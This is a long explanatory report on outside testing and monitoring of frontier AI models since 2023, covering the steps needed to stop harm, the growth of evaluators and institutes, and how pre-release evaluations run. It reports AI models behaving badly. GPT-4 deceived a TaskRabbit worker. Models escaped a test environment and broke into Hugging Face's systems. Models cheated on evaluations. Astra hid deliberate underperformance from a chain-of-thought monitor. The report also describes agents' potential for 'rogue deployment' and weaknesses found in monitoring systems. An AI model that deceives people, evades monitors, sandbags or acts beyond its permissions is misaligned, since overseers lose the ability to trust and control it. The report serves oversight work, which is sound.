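# Independent testing and monitoring of frontier AI since 2023, and whether it can stop harm

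## What testing and monitoring do, and what stopping harm requires

Testing and monitoring frontier AI means finding out what the most capable models can do, how they behave in use and whether the precautions around them work. The companies that build the models do much of this. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outsiders have done a growing share of it: specialist testing organisations, government institutes and, from March 2026, evaluators who work temporarily in the companies' offices.

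Testing and monitoring are meant to prevent harm, such as a cyberattack that someone plans with a model's help or damage from an AI system that goes beyond its instructions. They can reveal a danger, but preventing harm also requires someone who has the power to act on the findings and uses it before the damage happens.

### Models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. Models therefore leave the frontier as they fall behind, as GPT-4 did some time ago. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many other companies build products on a developer's model without training one, so they also have some of the power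 to shut off its use.

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People normally use it as part of an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Testing the model alone can give different results from testing the finished product, because only the product has the filter.

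An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as working in a repeated cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, keeps the cycle going and carries out the actions. Someone who asks an agent to repair a website might leave it alone for an hour while it reads the code, edits files, runs the site, works through the error messages and hands part of the job to a second agent. How much damage an agent can do depends on its action space, meaning the tools, permissions and connected systems it can reach. This space is usually large. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products on the market, counts a system as an agent only if it can in practice write to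 a computer and choose its own tools.

Agents make prevention harder because their actions can cause harm immediately, as when an agent deletes a database. A chatbot's dangerous answer causes harm only after a person acts on it, which takes time.

### Tests, audits, monitors and who runs them

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluation might measure whether a model can write working malware. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use of a model or harmful actions by it, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers, or restricting who gets access. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. An auditor might go through internal records to see whether staff reviewed dangerous conversations, as the company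 has promised in its policy.

A monitor is software or a staff member that checks a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm while the model runs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They say testing before release is limited because controlled conditions leave out much of what happens in real use, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Operation can begin well before public release, since developers use their models for their own research and coding.

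An incident here means an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Incidents with agents are harder to describe than incidents with a chatbot. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, attributes this to their wider abilities, their pursuit of goals rather than isolated tasks, and their structure, since one agent may contain several models or other AI systems. An evaluation can itself become an incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

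Developers' own staff normally do the core checks, testing whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which reports the practice of the Forum's member companies, describes three ways outsiders can add to this work. They can confirm the company's results by rerunning tests or checking the reasoning, study the same question with their own methods, or supply expertise and extra staff. The third is weak oversight, because an outside biologist who fills a gap in a company's test plan is still working to the company's plan.

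The argument for outside assessment is that developers have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer competes on capability, speed and market position while also judging whether its own product is too risky to release. The Frontier Model Forum answers that internal teams know their systems far better, so outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them. This is a fair point, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The knowledge gap also depends partly on the developers' own choices, since they decide how much outsiders can see, from a public interface to internal records. Assessing a model gives neither internal teams nor outsiders any power over it. An evaluator can report an alarming result, but the developer still controls the model.

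### Four steps and a clock

Preventing harm takes four steps, and a failure at any one of them allows the harm to occur. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar sequence for judging how a company monitors its internal agents: whether the monitors cover the activity, whether they are accurate, whether a warning reaches a suitable reviewer, and whether the review happens quickly enough.

The first requirement for stopping harm is that someone is monitoring the activity where it occurs. Running the best monitors on everything is very expensive, so developers often apply cheap ones broadly and keep the strong ones for activity they consider risky. Even a very small gap in coverage can matter. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, according to Charnock and colleagues, yet its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led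 to the Hugging Face break-in.

Next, the monitor or tester has to judge correctly whether the behaviour is harmful. Either can miss harmful behaviour or raise an alarm over harmless behaviour. False alarms are more serious than they look, because they fill the review queue and delay the response to real warnings.

Then someone has to decide to act on the warning. It can get lost before it reaches them, for instance when a later filter discards a case that an earlier one had flagged. A manager can also receive the warning, judge the risk acceptable and do nothing.

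Last, the action has to take effect in time. Charnock and colleagues note that monitoring often runs after the fact, so that the harmful action may be over before anyone reviews the record. Written out, the condition for preventing harm is:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

The time taken to stop harm is measured from the start of the event and has three parts. Detection time ends when someone able to act knows of the event, decision time when that person orders a stop, and action time when the harmful activity has ceased. Only the total matters, so a monitor that raises a flag within a second achieves little if nobody reads the flag over a weekend.

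People who guard buildings and networks have worked with this condition for decades. In a training exercise from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, intruders need 130 seconds to enter a site, take nuclear material and get out, and guards need 50 seconds to respond. If the alarm sounds when the intruders have come through the building's door, 75 seconds remain, which is enough. If it sounds only after they have gathered the material, 35 seconds remain, and they escape before the guards arrive, even if the sensor works perfectly. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, wrote in Times Higher Education that a network's protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it.

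In that version, a defender can stop harm either by detecting, deciding and acting faster or by making the harm take longer, as walls and locks do. With agents, a developer can also hold an action until it has been checked. Charnock and colleagues cite Google's description of "policy engines", programs that compare each action an agent proposes with fixed rules and then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. An action cannot do harm while it is held, so the speed of the response no longer matters for that action. However, checking delays every harmless action too, and the rules still have to identify the harmful ones.

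How quickly a harm must be detected and stopped depends on the harm. Somebody who uses a chatbot's advice to build a weapon may need months, so a weekly review of conversations could catch them. An agent with access to live systems may cause harm within minutes. *AIR* (2026), which presents an incident-response system for agents, therefore measures response times within the agent's own working cycle. It separately measures how long it takes to detect an incident and how long it takes to contain it and repair the damage. Repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work on the task. The corresponding times in ordinary computer security are often days or months, but they cover whole breaches, so they are not directly comparable.

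If a model is tested before release and is not yet in use, the developer can take as long as competition allows to decide what to do about the results. This advantage shrinks once the company's own staff are using the model at work.

### How the chances multiply

Since all four steps have to succeed, the chance of a stop is a product:

P(stop) = P(covered) × P(recognised, if covered) × P(acted on, if recognised) × P(in time, if acted on)

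Each chance after the first is conditional, meaning it counts only the cases that got through the previous step. The precedent is again a nuclear security calculation, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014). The agency computes the chance of interrupting an intruder at a barrier by multiplying the chance that a sensor detects the intruder, the chance that a guard reads the alarm correctly and passes it on, and the conditional chance that the response force then arrives before the intruder has finished.

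In an example with invented figures, a developer's monitoring covers 90% of dangerous events and recognises 80% of those it covers. Action follows in 90% of the recognised cases, and it comes in time in half of those. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.324, so 324 of every 1,000 dangerous events are stopped. Of the other 676, 100 fall outside the monitoring, 180 are covered but not recognised, 72 are recognised but bring no action, and 324 bring action that comes too late. About two thirds of the events are therefore not stopped, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

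| Step | Chance in the example | Events stopped per 1,000 if this chance rises by 0.1 | Events stopped per 1,000 if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.9 | 360 | 360 |
| Recognised | 0.8 | about 365 | 405 |
| Acted on | 0.9 | 360 | 360 |
| In time | 0.5 | about 389 | 648 |

Speed is the best step to improve in this example because it is the weakest. Raising any one chance by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other three to the total, so the gain is largest at the weakest step. Even if the other three chances were perfect, the total could not exceed 0.5. The table doesn't show how much effort each improvement takes, and the priorities could change if raising speed took several times as much effort as raising accuracy by the same amount.

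Improving one step can also weaken another. Suppose the developer adds a second human check, which raises recognition from 0.8 to 0.95 but slows the process, so that action comes in time in only 0.4 of cases. The product falls to about 0.31, which means the monitoring prevents slightly less harm even though it scores much better on the usual measure.

In any real use of the formula, the four figures have to describe the same events. Multiplying a recognition rate from easy laboratory cases by a response time from a routine drill gives a meaningless number. Averages also overstate the strength of the defence when somebody is looking for a way round it. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training text on nuclear security, rates a whole site by its worst path, the one on which the defenders' chance is lowest. An attacker who knows which tenth of the traffic goes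 unmonitored will use that tenth, so coverage of 0.9 gives no protection against them.

Matter also separates interrupting an intruder from neutralising one, since guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. Similarly, closing an attacker's AI account within a minute stops the attacker only if they have no other account.

### Four kinds of stop

The narrowest way to stop harm is to refuse a single request. Either the model declines because it was trained to, or a filter blocks the question or the answer. The developer normally controls both, and a company that builds a product on the model can add its own filters. Refusal is the fastest way to stop harm because people set the rule in advance and software only applies it. It is also the easiest to get around, because the user can rephrase the request and try again.

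Suspending an account cuts off a person or organisation, rather than blocking a single request. The developer usually controls this too, or else the cloud company through which the customer uses the model does. Suspension suits misuse that shows only as a pattern across many conversations, each of which looks harmless on its own. Detecting the pattern takes time, during which the user can continue the misuse.

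Halting a run means stopping an agent in the middle of its task, or stopping a model's training. Whoever operates the harness and the computers can do it. For agents running inside a developer, that is the developer's staff, but for an agent that a bank has connected to its own systems, it may well be the bank, and the developer might not know that anything is wrong. Halting does not undo what the agent has already done, so a clean-up is often needed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists containment actions that need better tools, including isolating the affected machine and going back to an earlier version of the model known to be safe. Outside evaluators normally cannot halt a run. Even for those who work inside a company, the procedures that Charnock and colleagues discuss for a serious finding consist of telling a senior employee, the board or a government body.

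The broadest of the four ways to stop harm is to withhold a model before release or withdraw it afterwards. The developer's management decides whether to do this, unless a law gives an authority the power to order it. It is the only one of the four that deals with a danger in the model itself, but it also burdens users the most, because harmless users lose the model along with harmful ones. Withdrawal works only if the developer still holds the only copies. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have downloaded them, and no one can recall those copies.

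## How the layers were added, from GPT-4 to late 2026

When OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, no British or American government body tested frontier models before release, and only OpenAI could decide to withhold the model. Outsiders saw it early because OpenAI invited them. Most later layers also depended on the developer's consent. Governments and companies usually added them after a new model caused alarm, a summit called for a result or something went wrong.

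### The test of GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law to probe early versions of GPT-4 for dangerous answers, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI described their work in a system card, an account of the model's risks in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It acknowledged there that most of the people it chose had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

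An evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Beth Barnes, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, led the team. A model that could rent servers, install itself on them and earn the money to pay for them might be very hard to shut down.

ARC's team had access to several early versions of the model but not the final one. It could not fine-tune the early versions (train them further on examples of a particular task), and OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning might have changed the results.

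The team built a simple agent around GPT-4, which could run commands, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then asked whether this agent, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. They tried parts of the problem separately:

- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person
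- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making a sensible plan that took account of the agent's own weak points
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- getting people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help

The TaskRabbit job made the test famous. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and the worker asked, half in jest, whether it was a robot. When the researchers had the model reason out loud, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the fuller account from ARC's team shows that the researchers provided the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring someone. Their help makes the episode weaker evidence of independent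 planning, although GPT-4 did generate the false excuse itself.

The team found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. They made things up, and their complex plans often failed partway through. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary and wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, and fine-tune it, before anyone could reliably judge the released version. That version could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' weaknesses. OpenAI published this caveat when it released the model, before those tests had been done.

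The conclusion was still very probably right. In later measurements by the same team, GPT-4 completed only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. But the release was safe in this respect because the model was weak, and the test could not have shown that a stronger final version was safe too. The team kept using its method and, in a follow-up, built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, arguing that multiple-choice questions and programming contests reveal little about what a model can do in the real world. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

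ARC tested GPT-4 from outside, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had also expanded its own monitoring, detection and response against misuse for hacking. Developer monitoring is therefore at least as old as outside testing of frontier models, though in 2023 it mostly meant watching what users asked for.

### Promises and institutes, 2023

Governments responded within months. In April 2023 Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) described the commitments as meant to ensure that products are safe before release. The companies promised internal and external security testing. This promise covered only models more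 powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, so it excluded GPT-4 and everything else already on the market.

A promise to test a model doesn't specify what happens if the result is bad. To address this, METR proposed what developers came to call a frontier safety policy or framework. In it, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for them and lists the safeguards it must have before it continues. Anthropic piloted the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three early policies it compared provided for testing during training and before and after deployment, but expressed only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. A framework attaches a consequence to a test result, at least on paper, but the company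 that wrote it also applies it and can change it.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, objected to this arrangement, saying that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, during which Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the first state body of its kind. The United States founded a counterpart the same week, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was housed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards.

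Neither institute could demand a model from a developer. The British government was reluctant to legislate early, partly because it feared that technical progress would make a law obsolete. The American government came closer to compelling companies. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required them to report on their most advanced models and computing clusters, and METR submitted comments that October. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office in January 2025.

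### Access on paper, 2024

At first, the institutes had no settled way of getting access to unreleased models, and by April 2024 many developers had still not shared their most advanced ones before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. The request was reasonable, since a developer facing two sets of tests would have to prepare for both, but waiting also suited the companies because they could release models in the meantime. The two governments agreed that month to work together and to carry out at least one joint test.

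At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR later counted twelve published policies, up from one in September 2023. By February 2025 its list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

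The European Union's AI Office, also founded in May 2024, has legal backing for its requests to developers because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements, which gave it access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The agreements gave government testing a regular basis, although it remained voluntary and covered two companies.

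### Two institutes lose the word "safety", 2025

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took the new name to mean that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others.

The American change came in June and was more political. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resisting what the administration saw as excessive regulation abroad.

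The renaming changed testing less than the politics suggest. CAISI stayed within NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements, and still evaluated AI abilities that might threaten national security, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But the renaming did narrow what government testers were likely to look for. For example, a model that deceives its users in everyday work fits less easily into a list of national security threats than one that can write malware.

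In January 2025 METR questioned whether testing before release was enough, arguing that models can be dangerous before the public gets them. That October it published its first review of a company's own risk report, in which Anthropic assessed the danger that its models might sabotage work inside the company. Such a review examines the developer's evidence and reasoning, whereas METR's work on GPT-4 had examined only the model.

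### Into the companies, 2026

By 2026, models had become capable enough to make this argument much harder to dismiss. METR's measure had risen from four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. A developer can start using a model that works alone for that long before releasing it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training.

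In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing. This was a judgement about what could happen, not a report that it had, and no outsider could have reached it by testing public products.

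The American government widened its own access in the same period. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with further developers, which brought most of the leading American companies into voluntary testing. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) summarised press reports that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because the model could assist cyberattacks. Similar concerns had blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. Hashim called this a licensing regime in practice and welcomed it, but complained that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

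After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help reconstruct what happened. METR took no payment for the work. The incident drew attention to evaluators little known outside the field. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described them as having occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months before.

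Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September to place independent evaluators within his company, after some of its researchers had left and voiced fears about the technology. Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord signalled that there would be no federal regulation for the time being. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The state had also required developers to report serious incidents since January.

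Anthropic then gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI moved more slowly on permanent access and said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. That month, though, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran the test. They too found new vulnerabilities.

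The US government was reorganising again by then. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* treated its creation as an admission that federal strategy could not rest on voluntary promises alone. CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

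### The layers in order

| Layer | Date | Who runs it | What it examines | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models in use | In place at GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Developers | Users' requests and models' answers; later also agents' actions | The developer can block a request or an account; outsiders cannot |
| Outside testing before release | GPT-4, tested before March 2023 | Third-party evaluators such as METR | What an unreleased model can do | No |
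| Safety frameworks | September 2023 | Developers | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and what safeguards it needs | Only through the developer's own management |
| Government testing institutes | November 2023 | UK AISI, CAISI and others | Mainly abilities that matter for national security | No; developers give access voluntarily |
| Supervision under the AI Act | AI Office founded May 2024 | European Commission | General-purpose models and their documentation | Yes; it can request information and corrective measures, and fine developers |
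| Outside review of risk reports | October 2025 | METR | A developer's evidence about its own risks | No |
| Incident reporting by law | January 2026 | State of California | Serious incidents involving frontier models | It compels a report, but not a stop |
| Embedded evaluation | Trial in March 2026, wider from autumn | METR and others | Internal models, monitoring, records and staff knowledge | No |
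| White House review of releases | June 2026 | Two White House offices | Risk of cyberattacks | It delayed releases in practice, without a published standard |

Evaluators and institutes have gained much more access since 2023, but their power to act has hardly changed. The ARC team had early versions of one model, and METR now has desks at Anthropic. The European Commission and the White House can put pressure on a developer from outside, but that power did not come from the evaluators' growing access.

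### Growth in money and staff

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR had declared to the tax authorities for 2024. The new sum is about five times as large, but the figures are not directly comparable because donors can pay a commitment over several years. For example, in October 2024 the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund based at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). That is nearly three times METR's contributions for that year, so most of the money must have gone to RAND or reached METR later.

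Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, also grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations. This shows that government testing has become routine, though the count doesn't measure how thorough each one was.

The government institutes vary greatly in size. Britain's started with an exceptional £100 million. The American institute received $10 million in March 2024, and Congress then cut funding, although the Biden administration had requested an increase. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Australia 29.9 million Australian dollars over four. Japan's institute has employed about 23 people. METR has raised more in half a year than Canada or Australia has budgeted for its institute over several years.

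Independent testers are still tiny beside the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the research firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. xAI did not respond. The other three called the estimate too low, and Anthropic said it "materially understates" the number of its people who reduce risk, but none offered a better figure. If the true number were twice as high, safety staff would still be under 7% of the workforce, though about 15 times as many people as METR employs.

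The new money will not close this gap quickly. Barnes told Business Insider that METR has struggled to find enough researchers despite its fundraising (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Developers want the same experts and can offer higher pay and a closer view of the technology. Hashim reports that universities are losing experts in a similar way. Their professors of economics, philosophy and political science have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

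The tests are also becoming more expensive. One evaluator told Axios that to test whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. They would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised this with a frontier developer, the company replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

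## How outsiders test a model before release

Before outsiders can test an unreleased model, its developer has to give them access and agree with them on what to test and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, to find out how far the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both organisations published details, so the test is unusually easy to follow.

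### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess a model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often hear of a test only 10 to 14 days ahead. Evaluators have little leverage to ask for more time because no law requires an outside test.

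The developer then gives the testers access to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio received a pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and two versions with safeguards. For tests of the model's abilities, OpenAI switched off its classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Testers can use the helpful-only version to learn what the model can do, and the versions with safeguards to learn how much of that a member of the public could get out of it.

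An evaluator has to pick the steps toward a biological weapon that would stop most people and turn those into tasks, because nobody can test a model on the whole process. OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle for beginners is laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio therefore asked Astra difficult questions about failed virology experiments. It also tested whether the model could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers and find ways around biosecurity screening.

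The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries different prompts, gives the model suitable tools and lets it work long enough to show its full ability. The limit on working time makes a large difference. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks in which each model is allowed 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps the scores of different models comparable but understates what they can do. In longer simulations, UK AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would improve further with more. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly if the evaluator had only four days to look for it.

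Scoring choices can also change a test's conclusion. In one of its own biology tests, OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions. The published percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, the rate at which experts agreed on the right answer. Astra's score is 63% if refusals and evasions count as wrong, which is below the threshold, and 86% if they are excluded, which is above it.

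| How to treat the 16 refusals | Score | Above the 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 86% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 90% | Yes |

OpenAI reports the first and third figures and bases its judgement on the third because that is the cautious choice. SecureBio leaves refusals out. Both methods are defensible, but readers comparing scores from two organisations need to know which method each used.

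Evaluators also have to read what the model did, because a good score may come from a shortcut. OpenAI found that some versions of a model had inferred the number of correct answers in a protein test from the name of a computer setting, which included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

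Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. Human virologists average about 22%. The AI tools Astra rebuilt reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on the screening test, but one of Astra's answers was the first plan to earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts questioned whether that plan would be efficient or reliable in practice, and they found it less alarming than its score alone would make it seem.

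The developer usually reviews the findings before they become public and can point out mistakes in the test set-up. The Frontier Model Forum considers these reviews most useful when both sides have time to discuss the findings repeatedly. When deciding on Astra's release, OpenAI rated the model "High" for biology, the level for helping beginners with known threats. It judged from its own tests that Astra fell short of "Critical", the level for helping experts create new threats.

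Publication is the last and least regulated step. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Other evaluators' results appear only in the developer's system card, which may give a score with little explanation of the method behind it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

### What each kind of access makes possible

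Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three broad levels of access. With black-box access an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the development records. Their paper, which the defence think tank RUSI published with Google's support, draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. In practice, evaluators receive particular items rather than a whole level:

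| What the evaluator receives | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query access | Setting tasks and scoring the answers | Why the model succeeded or failed |
| A version without refusals | Measuring abilities that refusals would mask | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
| Visible chain of thought | Looking for deception, shortcuts and guesses about the test | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
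| Model weights | Training the model further and studying its internal activity | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents | Checking the developer's methods and conclusions | Errors that appear only when someone reruns the tests |

Testers who can only query a model may be unable to tell whether it gave a wrong answer on purpose or couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI demonstrated this with a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When its researchers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on purpose, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read the chain of thought still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

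The experiment measured whether the models could hide an ability when told to, so it is not evidence that either model does so unprompted. But it means that an evaluator who can't read a model's chain of thought has little chance of noticing a hidden ability, and that the chance is shrinking even for evaluators who can read it.

Developers do not provide this access consistently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo had never seen the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's direct predecessor, so it could not check whether Astra recognised tests more often than Sol did, and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI had a related problem in long hacking simulations, where up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see in place of the full text were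 missing.

Testers with access to the weights can also measure how easily someone could undo a safeguard. In October 2026, UK AISI studied protein models with public weights and found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was effective, though the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Questioning the models could not have revealed this, because it does not change them. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2022, so it could not test whether further training would undo that model's safeguards.

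Internal documents let outsiders judge the test itself. For instance, capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, are a common test of hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a reviewer ask whether such an exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles. To repeat the developer's test, an outsider also needs the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules, since small changes to any of them can alter the result.

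Developers have a real reason to be careful about access, because thieves can steal model weights from an evaluator and many criminals would like to have a helpful-only model. Hurel and colleagues describe the result as a stalemate, in which companies limit access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information for a proper assessment. They recommend measures familiar from other secure work, such as granting access for a fixed period and only to what the task requires. These would address the security objection, but a developer that prefers not to be examined closely could still cite it.

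### How government testing differs

Government institutes follow much the same steps, but they can draw on classified knowledge, and developers often give them models with fewer safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says outside help is particularly useful in classified fields, where companies may lack the data and expertise. A company would struggle to judge whether its model's answer about a weapon is dangerously accurate if the correct answer is classified.

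Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's voluntary testing in May 2026. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the agreements are commitments rather than contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI looks at hacking, biological weapons and agents that might be hard to control. Developers frequently send it versions of their models with some of the safeguards removed.

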